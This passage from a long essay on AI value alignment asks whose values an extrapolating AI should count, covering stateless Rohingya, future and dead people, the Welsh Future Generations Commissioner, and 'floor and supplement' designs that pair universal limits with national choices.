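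Blatter and Schlenker's idea could be adapted to divide each person's weight among states according to the years they have lived in each, with the shares adding up to one. A Rohingya man of 30 who fled at 21 would have 70% of his weight in Myanmar's base and 30% in Bangladesh's. Anyone who had spent their life under some state's laws would count exactly once. A government would also gain less by expelling people, at least at first. But a Rohingya child born in a camp in Bangladesh would have no weight in Myanmar, and about 46% of stateless people whose ages UNHCR knows are children.

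One option is to create a global base for everyone left out. Its members would have little in common except that no state had included them. An AI that extrapolated their values would govern no territory and could not open a school or issue a work permit, but it might still be useful as a negotiator. If states' AIs were discussing where refugees should settle, it could at least oppose a plan that suited every government but no refugees. But states might exclude more people if there were another base to put them in.

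One option is to require states to include stateless people. A 1961 convention already commits its members to giving nationality to children born on their territory who would otherwise be stateless. A willing government can do a great deal. In 2025, Thailand gave nationality to 19,200 stateless people and permanent residence to about 87,700 others, who can apply for nationality after five years. But worldwide, only 46,100 stateless people gained or confirmed a nationality that year. At that rate, it would take almost a century to reach the 4.5 million whom UNHCR knows about, even if no more children were born stateless.

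States might more readily accept a duty to include people in an AI's extrapolation base than a duty to make them citizens, because inclusion doesn't oblige a state to let them work or stay. That is also the remedy's weakness, since Bangladesh could include the values of every Rohingya in its camps and still keep them there, and its officials could claim that the refugees had been heard.

Residence with a fixed starting date seems the best of the four rules for people who have settled somewhere. For people a state has recently expelled, dividing their weight is fairer because it does not treat the expulsion as final. Neither rule helps someone living in a state that ignores it.

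### Who answers the surveys?

Designers who relied on existing data on values would probably miss many of these people unintentionally. The World Values Survey's rules require national teams to sample adults living in private households, whatever their citizenship. In principle, this includes the Ivorian farmer and counts the nurse in Germany and the dentist in Argentina once each. The survey does not normally reach people in refugee camps. National teams can also sample more narrowly than the rules require. In Qatar, where most residents are foreigners, the 2010 survey interviewed only citizens.

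Even if interviewers went to the camps, a random sample of 1,200 people in Bangladesh would contain only about eight Rohingya, too few to show what they value. Surveys of students and teachers, which gave Fischer and Schwartz their largest set of countries, are even worse at representing people who often cannot go to school. To learn what the Rohingya want, researchers would have to survey them separately, in their own language and without the camp authorities present.

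An AI that could extrapolate each individual's values would not need a sample. But if designers trained it on survey answers or internet text, as they train models today, a person could formally be in the base and still have almost no effect on the result.

### People who cannot object

Yudkowsky's reasons on Arbital for including babies and uncontacted tribes also cover any cryonics patients who could be revived, people whose bodies or brains were frozen after death in the hope that future medicine could restore them. These reasons are not equally strong for stateless people.

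Ignoring the Rohingya is as wrong as ignoring any other powerless living people, whether or not anybody will complain on their behalf. Probably the most important reason to include them is that they will live in the future the AI shapes. Avoiding offense to relatives is a strong reason to include a baby in Oslo, but a weak one for an uncontacted tribe, whose relatives are just as isolated, or a refugee whose family lives in the same camp. If the reason for including people is to avoid angering anyone, people whose anger has no effect will come last.

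State-by-state bases are also less simple than one that includes everyone now alive, because each state must decide who its members are, and stateless people are left out when no state counts them. A species-wide base would count the farmer, the teacher, the nurse and the dentist once each, regardless of citizenship.

An AI could in principle give weight to what uncontacted people would want without anyone contacting them, which an election cannot do. Brazil generally leaves isolated peoples in the Amazon alone, partly because outsiders bring diseases to which they have no immunity. Giving them a vote would require contact that might kill them. The AI would have very little evidence of what they would want, though. It could be fairly sure that they wanted to stay healthy and keep their forest, but it would be guessing on most other questions.

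## Future and past people as members

An AI could learn something about what uncontacted people want because they exist, but nobody can yet learn anything about the people who will be born in 2330, or even say who they will be. Yet governments are already helping to decide how hot those people's summers will be, what waste will lie under their towns and which constitutions they will inherit.

### How a policy changes who is born

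The all-affected principle seems to give future people a strong claim to a say in decisions that affect them, although they cannot take part in making them. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö points out in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that the principle would then require something impossible. He tries to defend it by arguing that major political decisions don't affect distant generations in the usual sense of making someone better or worse off.

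His argument rests on the *non-identity problem*, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. Suppose Austria can store toxic waste cheaply, which will foul the groundwater in Linz after 300 years, or at greater expense, which won't. The cheap method allows lower taxes, so some people change jobs, move and meet different partners. Even couples who would have married anyway conceive at different times, and so have different children. These changes spread with each generation. Parfit thought it plausible that after three centuries, nobody in the community would have been born if the other policy had been chosen.

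Suppose Austria chooses the cheap policy, and Anna is born in Linz in 2330. The water often makes her ill, but she is glad to be alive. Under the expensive policy she would never have existed, and a healthier stranger would have lived in her place. The cheap policy therefore didn't make Anna worse off. The stranger has no complaint either, because she never exists.

Hardly anyone concludes that Austria may pollute the water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* treats it as clear that choices like this are often wrong. Tännsjö agrees but thinks such a choice can be wrong without wronging anyone in particular. On his view, Anna has no claim to a vote, though Austria still ought to pay for safe storage.

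The political theorist Clare Heyward also asked in 2008 whether the affected principle can include future people despite the non-identity problem. The answer depends largely on what it means to affect someone. In ordinary speech, water that makes Anna ill affects her, whoever else might have been born. Some philosophers would also say that Austria harms Anna if it causes her to live below a decent minimum, even if she would otherwise not have existed. The problem hardly arises for a child due next month, who will probably be born whatever parliament decides this week. In *The non-identity problem in climate ethics*, Nedevska argues that there is often good reason to ignore the problem in practical politics, but that it can matter in climate lawsuits. Unlike a parliament, which can ban pollution without naming a victim, a court may want to know whom the polluter has harmed.

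### Laws that outlive their voters

The all-subjected principle largely avoids this difficulty, because a law can bind Anna even if she owes her existence to it. In his 2020 dissertation, also called *Who Should Decide?*, Andreas Bengtson imagines a country that votes to conscript everyone born after a certain date for a year, starting on their nineteenth birthday. The army already has enough soldiers, but the voters think military discipline will improve young people's characters and don't trust the young to choose it for themselves. The law is directed only at people who have not been born when the vote takes place. Bengtson concludes that the all-subjected principle gives them a claim to take part.

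One reply is that the oldest of them can vote at 18, a year before their service starts, and parliament can repeal the law. Each generation likewise inherits most laws and can change them. The claim is stronger when later voters cannot easily undo a decision, as with a constitutional clause that only a very large majority can amend.

Under Bauböck's stakeholder principle, Anna has a larger stake in Austria's future than a 90-year-old voter. Bauböck also thinks of a state as a community that continues across generations. But before Anna is conceived, Austria has no particular person to give citizenship to, and no one can tell whether her ancestors will stay in the country. The principle fits her better if she becomes a member at birth and today's members have a duty to leave her a country that still governs itself well.

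Bengtson rejects both the affected and the subjected principles. He explores the view that democracy is valuable because it is part of how people relate as equals, which requires that they can talk to one another and adjust to what the others do. Since we can do neither with people who don't exist yet, he would leave them out even of decisions on climate policy. This explains well why Anna's lack of a vote in 2026 doesn't insult her as Swiss women's exclusion insulted them. But it gives her no protection, which she needs because she can't respond to us.

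### Seats for the unborn

Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren proposed in 1983 that legislatures reserve some seats for representatives of future people, and Andrew Dobson later made a similar proposal. Kavka and Warren compared these representatives to lawyers and trustees, who already act for the dead and for unborn heirs. Tännsjö objects that future people, unlike voters, cannot dismiss a representative who serves them badly.

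He also asks which future people the representatives would speak for. Suppose policy A leads to ten billion very happy people, and policy B to eleven billion different people whose lives are barely worth living. If the representatives speak for whoever will actually exist, they will report that their constituents are content with either policy. If they speak for everyone who might exist, policy B wins by eleven billion votes to ten billion, even though it is the worse policy.

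Weighting votes by what each possible person has at stake gives the better result here. If each happy person has 50 times as much to gain from existing, the supporters of A have 500 billion votes and the supporters of B have 11 billion. But then a policy that produced more than 500 billion barely worthwhile lives would beat A. Parfit called this sort of result the *repugnant conclusion*. Tännsjö accepts it, but he knows that many people don't. He also thinks that representing possible people takes the idea of representation too far.

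A more modest proposal, from the political theorist Kristian Skagen Ekeli, would let a third of a legislature's members delay a law or demand a referendum on future people's behalf. These members would still answer to living voters, and they could misuse the power to obstruct laws they disliked for other reasons. But they couldn't pass laws by themselves, so nobody would have to decide how many votes the unborn deserve.

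### Concern without votes

The other main position is that we owe the unborn concern but not votes. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, argues that representing people counts as a form of participation only if they can authorize their representatives. Appointing someone to speak for the unborn may lead to better decisions, but in his view it is "not a matter of rights". Johnson (2006), in *Deliberative Democracy and Precautionary Public Reasoning*, argues that some policies, such as those on energy and nuclear waste, should be justifiable to future people as well as to existing ones.

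Tännsjö wants living voters to look for the morally right answer about the future instead of adding up interests. He appeals to a theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If 1,001 people vote independently on a question with two answers, and each has a 51% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 74% of the time, and more often with more voters. But if self-interest lowers each voter's chance to 49%, the majority will be right only about 26% of the time, and less often with more voters. The living are often tempted to favour themselves in decisions about the future, so the theorem gives little reason to trust the majority when future people most need it to be right.

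### The Welsh commissioner

Wales has had an official to speak for future people since 2016. The Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires Welsh ministers, councils and health boards to consider the long-term effects of their actions. The Future Generations Commissioner advises them and can review how well they meet this duty. A public body must take all reasonable steps to follow the commissioner's recommendations, unless it has a good reason not to or finds another way to achieve the same aim. The commissioner has no vote in the Welsh parliament and cannot block a decision.

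The best-known result concerns a new stretch of the M4 motorway around Newport, on which the Welsh government planned to spend more than a billion pounds. A planning inspector recommended building it, but Sophie Howe, then the commissioner, argued that the plan misapplied the Act. In June 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled the road. He gave its cost as a reason, but said he would have rejected it anyway because of the damage to the environment. Howe's intervention probably helped, though Drakeford might have reached the same decision without her. The cancellation may not be final, because the M4 was on the agenda again by October 2026. Ahead of an announcement, Future Generations Wales published a warning from Howe's successor, Derek Walker, in *Don't take Wales backwards, warns Future Generations Commissioner for Wales*.

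The Act gives individuals little to enforce. In 2019 a High Court judge refused to let campaigners rely on it to save a school, because she considered its duties too general for a court to apply. The commissioner therefore depends mostly on persuasion. Ministers are free to reject the call in Future Generations Wales' *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*.

In the foreword to Future Generations Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026), Ameerah, an invented ten-year-old living in 2050, thanks today's Wales for clean air and bold choices. If Wales chose differently, another child might be born instead, and Tännsjö would say that this child, too, had nothing to complain of as long as her life was worth living. But Wales's Future Generations Commissioner doesn't need to know which children will exist, just as an architect can put fire doors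 in a school before its pupils are conceived, because any pupils will need them.

### The living as seed

CEV raises the same question about the unborn. A person can be an *object* of other people's volitions, as Ameerah is when Welsh voters want her to have clean air. A person is a *source* if the AI extrapolates their own volition and combines it with everyone else's. CEV treats living people as both, but the unborn only as objects.

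Yudkowsky leaves future people out of the group whose values the AI would extrapolate, though not because he thinks they matter less. He expects at least trillions of future lives, and says they might seem to outweigh the six billion people alive in 2004. But he writes that those six billion "carry the seed complexity", by which he seems to mean the many drives and moral feelings from which later people's values will grow. He thinks at least some of the key decisions rightly belong to the living, though future generations should be able to rethink them.

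He also expects extrapolation to supply some of what descendants would otherwise contribute. The AI should look far enough ahead to find practices that seem normal now but we would later regard as crimes, as we now regard slavery. It should also check whether anything we do threatens parts of the future we will come to value.

Suppose, however, that the AI could give everyone now alive a thousand years of luxury by using up resources that later generations will need, leaving them with short, poor lives. Everyone in the extrapolation base would gain. Many people would object for their grandchildren's sake, and under Yudkowsky's rules about coherence a determined minority might block the plan. But this protects later generations only if enough living people still care, after extrapolation, about strangers born centuries later.

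Yudkowsky himself describes a similar failure. Suppose only 20% of people turn out to be kind. The rest might support a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them. The rule would not harm the living, apart from distressing those who cared, and the victims would have no say because they would not exist yet. His last safeguard is a *Last Judge*, also a living person, who looks at the result and can only approve or stop it.

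The living could also harm their descendants by protecting them from the wrong things. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Many would have tried to prevent interracial marriage, including most of those who wanted to abolish slavery. He asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and hopes that extrapolation would carry people beyond such prejudices. He also guesses, however, that extrapolated humanity might impose a permanent bill of rights on every later system, one that would hold even if people changed their minds. A permanent ban on torture would be easy to defend to Anna, but if the bill contained a mistake, it would subject her to the living far more completely than any constitution does now.

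### Counting people who might exist

An AI that extrapolated future people's values directly would treat those people as sources, but it would first have to know who they will be, and that depends on what it does. If it judged each plan by the values of the people that plan would produce, it could favour plans that produce easily satisfied people. Similarly, a government that taught every child to love obedience would win those children's approval when they grew up. If the AI instead used the values of everyone who might exist under any plan, it would face Tännsjö's problem with the eleven billion.

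If a quadrillion future people each counted as much as a living person, the eight billion people now alive would have less than a thousandth of 1% of the total weight. The AI's guesses about people who may never exist would determine almost the entire result.

Giving future people equal weight would also reward groups for having more children. Suppose two communities start at the same size, and couples average three children in one and two in the other. If everyone survives and marries within their own community, the first will have about five times as many people in the fourth generation of descendants. A community that expected the AI to count those descendants would have a reason to grow, or to convince the AI that it would. The designers could instead give each family line a fixed share, but then a child with many cousins would count for less than a child with none.

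These are good reasons not to extrapolate Anna today, but they don't justify a list that never changes. About 130 million babies are born each year, so a base fixed on 1 January would soon omit millions of living children. One of Arbital's reasons for including babies is that they will live in the future the AI shapes, which is equally true of a baby born on 2 January. Moret's rule, under which new minds join once they exist, would solve this problem. It wouldn't protect people from decisions made before their birth, and it would still reward groups for growing quickly, though they would have to raise actual children to benefit.

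### The dead

Today's decisions can also affect the dead. Bengtson's *Dead People and the All‐Affected Principle* (2020) argues that the affected principle requires democracies to include them, because we can harm them or change their legal position. Steve Jobs, for example, received 141 patents after he died. Unlike the unborn, the dead once had the chance to express their wishes. Bengtson's dissertation suggests that people could leave voting instructions in their wills for a trustee to carry out. But the dead can't learn something new and change their minds, so a trustee might keep casting votes that the person would have come to regret.

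An AI that extrapolated past people's volitions could correct for this, at least for those who left good records. Arbital accepts that their volitions would probably be less alien than those of animals or extraterrestrials, and that some of them contributed to the project. It still leaves them out, to keep the simple rule of including only people who are alive. If most extrapolated people think it fair to add Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, they can do so later, and if they don't, he will not be alive to object.

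A better reason to exclude the dead, such as Szilard, is that they will not have to live with the results. That they can't complain is a poor reason, just as it would be for ignoring uncontacted tribes. The dead also outnumber the living by more than ten to one, so giving them equal weight would give control of the future to people who will not be in it. It makes sense to still count anyone who dies after the designers fix the list, as protection against the killings Baum imagines.

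### Two bases over two centuries

A nation may look after its descendants better than humanity as a whole does. Many Estonians care whether anyone will speak Estonian in 2300. Norway saves its oil revenue in a fund for later generations and aims to spend only the expected return, about 3% a year. But buyers in other countries burn most of that oil, and the resulting warming will harm people everywhere. An AI that extrapolated only Norwegians' values might be generous to future Norwegians and careless about everyone else's descendants.

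A national base also matches the country less well over time. A base of Austrian citizens drawn up in 1900 would have included people in Prague, Kraków and Trieste, but not those in Eisenstadt, which was then in Hungary and is now the capital of an Austrian province. The Turkish cook's great-grandchildren may be Austrian in 2126, while the descendants of some Austrians in today's base will be Canadian.

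A species-wide base avoids that mismatch because everyone born later will descend from people in it, but it can still misrepresent them. Africans are a little under a fifth of the world's population now, and United Nations projections put them at well over a third by 2100. A base fixed today would therefore give African values much less weight than one drawn up at the end of the century. Adding people at birth would correct this. Updating a species-wide base requires only a record of births and deaths, while a national base also needs decisions about migrants, emigrants and borders.

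## A universal floor with local supplements

Designers may be able to combine a species-wide base with a national one. In a *floor and supplement* design, everyone's volition sets limits that no group may cross, and a bounded group decides within them. For example, humanity might forbid driving people from their homes and leave Austrians to run Austria's schools.

### Rights and fractions of a vote

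Human rights treaties already limit self-rule in roughly this way. Sex between men was a crime in Ireland when David Norris, a senator, took the country to the European Court of Human Rights. The court ruled in his favour in 1988, and Ireland repealed the law five years later. Foreign judges had protected Norris without joining the Irish demos, which fits Bauböck's distinction between hearing people, protecting them and making them members. Ireland's parliament kept control of the rest of its criminal law, within the treaty's limits.

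Koenig-Archibugi's *fuzzy citizenship* would instead give outsiders a share in the decisions. In mathematics, a set is fuzzy when things can belong to it by degrees, from 0 to 1. A person could likewise belong fully to one demos and slightly to many others. He would apply this idea by creating seats for non-residents in national parliaments, with more seats in richer countries because their decisions usually affect outsiders more.

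In the simplest version, foreigners' share of the seats would equal the country's share of world income. The United States has about a quarter of that income, and there are about 23 foreigners for every American. Each foreigner would therefore have

(0.25 ÷ 23) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1/70

of an American's vote. In Estonia, which has about 0.04% of the world's income, the fraction would be about one fifteen-millionth.

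Income is a crude measure of how much a country can affect others. Russia has only about 2% of the world's income, but it also has thousands of nuclear warheads. The fraction would also be the same for a Mexican whose town depends on American trade and a Mongolian whose town does not. Foreigners' representatives could vote on how American schools teach history, yet be outvoted on the one decision their constituents' lives depended on. A floor instead gives outsiders a decisive say in a few decisions and excludes them from most others.

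### Four ways to power Austria

An AI could apply a floor and supplement in four steps.

1. It lists the options.
2. It removes any option that humanity's extrapolated volition firmly opposes.
3. The community's extrapolated volition chooses among the rest.
4. If that choice would seriously affect outsiders, the AI refers it to a wider base that includes them. If the wider base rejects it, the community chooses again.

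Suppose Austria needs more electricity and has four options. It could flood a Slovene-speaking valley and evict the villagers without compensation, dam the Danube, put wind turbines on mountain ridges, or pay households and firms to use less power. Suppose also that a base can remove an option if at least 25% of its members firmly oppose it and few firmly support it. The percentages in the table are invented.

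| Option | Share of humanity firmly opposed | Austrians' first choice | Austrians' choice without the valley plan | Austrians' choice without the dam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood the valley | 70% | 36% | – | – |
| Dam the Danube | 4% | 30% | 46% | – |
| Build turbines | 1% | 20% | 32% | 58% |
| Use less power | 1% | 14% | 22% | 42% |

Flooding the valley is the most popular plan in Austria, but opposition from humanity as a whole rules it out. Austrians then prefer the dam. Because the dam would leave farmers downstream short of water, the AI consults a base made up of everyone in the countries along the Danube. In that base, 45% firmly oppose the dam, which rules it out too, and Austrians then choose the turbines.

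Only 4% of humanity opposed the dam, because the people it would harm are a tiny part of humanity. Romanians, for example, are about a quarter of 1%. If the AI had counted everyone in the world equally, the objections of the people harmed would have been lost among billions of people with no view. The wider base in the fourth step therefore has to match the people harmed, or the AI has to give much more weight to people with more at stake.

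With a species-wide base alone, CEV would probably have stopped the evictions and done nothing more, since Austrians disagree about the rest and most other people don't care. The supplement lets the AI act on a 58% majority, well short of the strong agreement CEV requires. Acting on that majority is easier to justify once the floor has removed the worst options, but the 42% might still ask why an AI should act on such a narrow one.

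The list in the first step matters too. A plan to flood the valley with the villagers' consent and build them new houses might have passed every test. But if whoever wrote the list left that plan out, it could not be chosen, whatever anyone's volition was.

### Listening for "no"

The second step relies on Yudkowsky's rule that an AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. He wanted it to be "conservative about saying 'yes,'" and to "listen carefully for 'no.'" People keep nearly all their possible futures if the AI rules out a narrow set, but lose nearly all of them if it steers them into one. In the example, firm opposition from a quarter of humanity is enough to save the valley, but even a large majority of humanity couldn't make Austria build turbines.

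The rule also guards against mistakes in extrapolation, because following an unexplained warning is less of a burden than following an unexplained command. Yudkowsky imagines that our distant future selves will probably place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

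Preventing a change can also do great harm. If a quarter of the world's people had firmly opposed ending slavery in 1800, a rule that let them block any change would have kept millions of people enslaved. To avoid this, the AI would have to treat keeping things as they are as one of the options, which people could remove like any other. But then a base could remove every option, for instance if a third of its members firmly opposed each of three plans. The designers would then need another rule, such as choosing the plan with the least opposition.

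Yudkowsky hesitated to put the rule in CEV's starting design because he feared that if people could change an AI's basic rules only by compromise, they would find it too hard to replace the programmers' first attempt. A universal floor with local supplements raises the same worry, because it fixes from the start which communities exist and what each may decide. The design could let humanity's volition revise this division later, but the communities would then govern themselves only as long as humanity agreed.

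### When the builders hold the veto

Arbital reverses these roles in its safeguard against the possibility that humanity would keep artificial people as slaves. The safeguard lets the contributors to the AI project veto what humanity would want.

The AI weights each contributor's vote by how much they contributed. The contributors can accept or reject humanity's result but can't amend it. If they reject it, they vote on a second extrapolation that leaves out people's disregard for others. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down safely.

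Arbital also tries to prevent strategic voting. The AI ignores any concern that the extrapolated people have about the check, so that they can't shape their result to get past it. It also ignores any hope the contributors have that the next round will suit them better, so that they judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow.

The contributors can therefore bring about only three outcomes: the original result, the revised one or a shutdown. A choice among three carries about 1.6 bits of information (log₂ 3). Yudkowsky gave the same figure in 2004, when he suggested that programmers might be allowed three tries at a starting design. He thought they should be extremely reluctant to look through sixteen for a good one.

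A floor can give its base far more control than this, because a veto on each item in a package is stronger than a veto on the whole package. If the base may remove any of four options, it can leave any of sixteen different lists, and if it removes three, it has made the choice for the community.

The two designs also protect different people. Arbital defends the contributors' veto with the principle that "our own power may not be used against us", which is a fair reason for engineers to refuse to switch on something monstrous. But contributors' votes depend on how much they contributed, so a rich investor could have more say than most of the engineers, and Chanda would have none.

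### Layers in current designs

Current designs for a universal floor rely on values people have stated in treaties, laws, surveys and company documents, and nobody has built one from extrapolated volitions.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) adapts Rawls's idea of an *overlapping consensus*, in which people with different religions and philosophies accept the same principles for different reasons. An AI could follow the principles of justice that its own society accepts in this way. Americans, for example, have criticized parole recommendation algorithms for departing from their criminal justice system's own standards of fairness.

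But Gabriel thinks local principles are not enough, for three reasons. A practice can have wide support in a society and still be oppressive. Decent societies also conflict because they disagree about what is right. Finally, it may be impossible to divide advanced AI by country. Governments have changed how the internet works locally, yet its basic protocols still shape how people use it everywhere.

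He suggests human rights for the global layer. Some people support them because they think human life is sacred, others because they think rights promote welfare. Scholars have also found justifications for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But human rights doctrine was mainly meant to govern how states treat individuals, so designers would still have to work out what it requires of an AI.

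More recent papers propose similar layers. Yao and colleagues think people share a few values about safety and welfare but legitimately disagree about most others. They recommend aligning models with cultural communities as a middle level, because a global average hides differences and tailoring a model to each individual takes a lot of data about that person. *Positive Alignment* argues that developers can handle some of safety centrally, but that a good life depends too much on local knowledge for anyone to define it centrally. Communities would customize models above a safety floor, so a parent might buy a set of values for homeschooling from an educational charity.

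In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain why limits should work as vetoes rather than as heavy weights. If an AI adds up scores for different values, a large enough gain on one can hide a severe violation of another. Slightly cheaper electricity for nine million Austrians could outweigh the eviction of 500 villagers. The paper proposes that an AI apply hard limits first. Where people still disagreed, it might present several views, adapt to the setting or let those affected decide. In a small trial with 91 difficult cases, the researchers judged that four current models handled the underlying conflict or uncertainty properly in only about 14% of their answers.

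Companies have also begun to publish layered policies. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (May 2025) listed how far OpenAI would customize ChatGPT for each country among the big open questions. OpenAI published its principles for local versions in February 2026. Under its localization policy, the Model Spec applies wherever the company deploys its models, and there are limits on what a local version can change. The policy has the form of a universal floor with local supplements, although the floor was written by a company.

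### Who writes the floor?

*Positive Alignment*, whose authors include employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, acknowledges that a handful of scientists largely determine the values of the most advanced models. OpenAI has surveyed more than a thousand people around the world and changed parts of the Model Spec in response, but it made the final decisions and rejected some of their proposals as too risky. OpenAI says it doesn't want to be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level", but anyone who sets a universal floor has to do some of that.

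One way to avoid the problem is to choose limits that don't depend on anyone's preferences. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) attempts this with a fixed minimum of accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness, which it prefers to CEV. The paper concedes that this combination comes from the Western Enlightenment, but argues that developers can check each item against something other than popular opinion. For example, they can check a model's accuracy against the facts and its honesty against what the model itself represents as true.

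This is persuasive for accuracy but much less so for lawfulness, which the paper ties to applying rules predictably. An official could apply Myanmar's 1982 citizenship law to the Rohingya predictably, competently and without lying, and an AI with only these four limits could help him do it. A floor that protects people needs some rule about how to treat them, and someone has to choose it.

Human rights supply rules for a universal floor, but agreement on a word can hide disagreement about its meaning. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 sets of AI principles, which found that they converged on five ideas, including fairness and privacy, but differed on what those ideas required. Private industry produced the largest share of these documents, and regions such as Africa and Central Asia had little part in writing them.

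A floor based on extrapolated volition would draw on everyone's values. Yudkowsky preferred this to writing a list of rights himself, because he expected to get at least three out of ten wrong. But the designers would still have to choose how much opposition is enough to rule out an option. In the Austrian example, the 25% threshold stops the dam, but a 50% threshold would let Austria build it.

### Road signs in Carinthia

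In 1972 German-speaking crowds in Carinthia, a province in southern Austria, tore down road signs that gave place names in both German and Slovene. The province and its Slovene-speaking minority argued about the signs for almost 40 years. If the AI had asked humanity whether Carinthia could remove the signs, hardly anyone outside Austria would have firmly objected. A floor that stops only what people around the world firmly object to will stop mass evictions, but not the many smaller decisions by which a majority can push a minority's language out of public life.

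The Slovene speakers had a more specific protection, because Austria had promised bilingual signs in the 1955 treaty by which the Allied powers restored its independence. Austria's Constitutional Court relied on that promise when it ruled for the minority in 2001, and a 2011 compromise settled on signs in 164 places. A floor could include similar guarantees, or let a minority veto decisions that mainly concern it. General opposition from humanity isn't a substitute for these protections, because most people have never heard of the dispute.

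Political dissenters face a similar danger from local versions of AI models. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* describes plans for a version of ChatGPT in the Emirati dialect, with restrictions that fit Emirati law. Someone involved told the news site Semafor that one goal was for it to "project a political line consistent with the monarchy's". OpenAI has promised never to use system messages, the hidden instructions a model receives before a conversation, to compromise objectivity in its own products. But the Emirati version would differ because of additional training, so that promise alone might not cover it. OpenAI also planned to keep offering its standard ChatGPT in the country, which would help dissenters only if they could use it safely.

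### A floor with no room above it

A floor can also forbid too much. Probably more than a quarter of the people alive today firmly oppose same-sex marriage. If their current objections counted toward the floor, Norway could not allow same-sex marriage. Extrapolation might change many of their minds, but nobody can be sure that it would, and designs based on stated values can't rely on it.

One answer is to limit the floor to preventing harm to others. Gabriel mentions John Stuart Mill's principle that people should be free to do as they wish unless it harms someone else. For example, two Norwegian men who marry do nothing to a disapproving stranger in another country. Some opponents would reply that the marriage harms society, so the designers would have to decide what counts as harm. Even so, a floor limited to harm would remove far fewer freedoms than one that counted every objection.

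Rights to goods and services can also reduce what is left for each country to decide. Gabriel points out that rights not to suffer violence have wide support but give designers little guidance about which goals to pursue. Rights to food, health care and education give more guidance but have much less support in practice. If the floor guaranteed everyone hospitals of an Austrian standard, they might cost more than Zambia's whole budget, leaving Zambians no public spending to decide on. The same rule would change little for Austrians. Richer countries could pay the difference, but they would then have less public money to allocate for themselves.

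### Small harms and powerful machines

Almost every decision has some effect abroad. Austrian wind turbines, for example, could lower electricity prices in Slovenia and reduce a power company's profits there. If any effect were enough to involve the wider base, communities would decide almost nothing alone. Miller's test is whether a decision seriously harms outsiders in ways they can't reasonably avoid. Under that test, the decision about the dam would be referred to the wider base, while Austria would decide about the turbines itself.

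However, that test misses harms that are serious only when added together. Austria produces less than 0.2% of the world's carbon dioxide, so no single Austrian decision has much effect on the climate, and the same is true of many other countries. The wider base would need to limit each country's total emissions and let the country choose how to stay within its limit. How to divide emissions among countries is a large political question, which a global floor could not leave to each country.

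The AI itself may be the largest spillover, since a powerful Austrian AI would threaten neighbouring countries even if it were only deciding where to put turbines. The wider base would have to approve the AI's capabilities before Austrians could safely use it to decide anything. If the AI were powerful enough to control the world, nearly every decision might go to the wider base, leaving very few for the local supplement.

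### What each side would still object to

A cosmopolitan could object that the floor rules out bad choices without requiring good ones. If Austrians spend their surplus on ski lifts instead of clinics in Lusaka, they may still be within its limits. Chanda can help to block an atrocity, but she has no say in how rich countries use most of the world's wealth. The cosmopolitan could add duties of aid to the floor, and many versions of human rights include some, but each added duty leaves communities with less to decide.

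A nationalist would object that a universal floor lets foreigners decide where self-rule ends. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's blanket ban on voting by prisoners broke the treaty. British MPs voted 234 to 22 in 2011 to keep the ban, and the government later satisfied the court with a small change that let some prisoners on temporary release vote. The ruling concerned who belonged to the demos itself. Britain had signed the treaty and could have left it, but a country might be unable to opt out of a floor that a superintelligence enforced.

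Still, small nations gain more from some limits than large ones do. Estonia could not stop the Soviet Union from annexing it in 1940, and a floor that forbade conquest would have protected its self-rule. A nationalist who wants that protection for Estonia has to accept the same limit on what Estonia may do to others. She can reasonably ask for a short list of prohibitions and a say in any additions.
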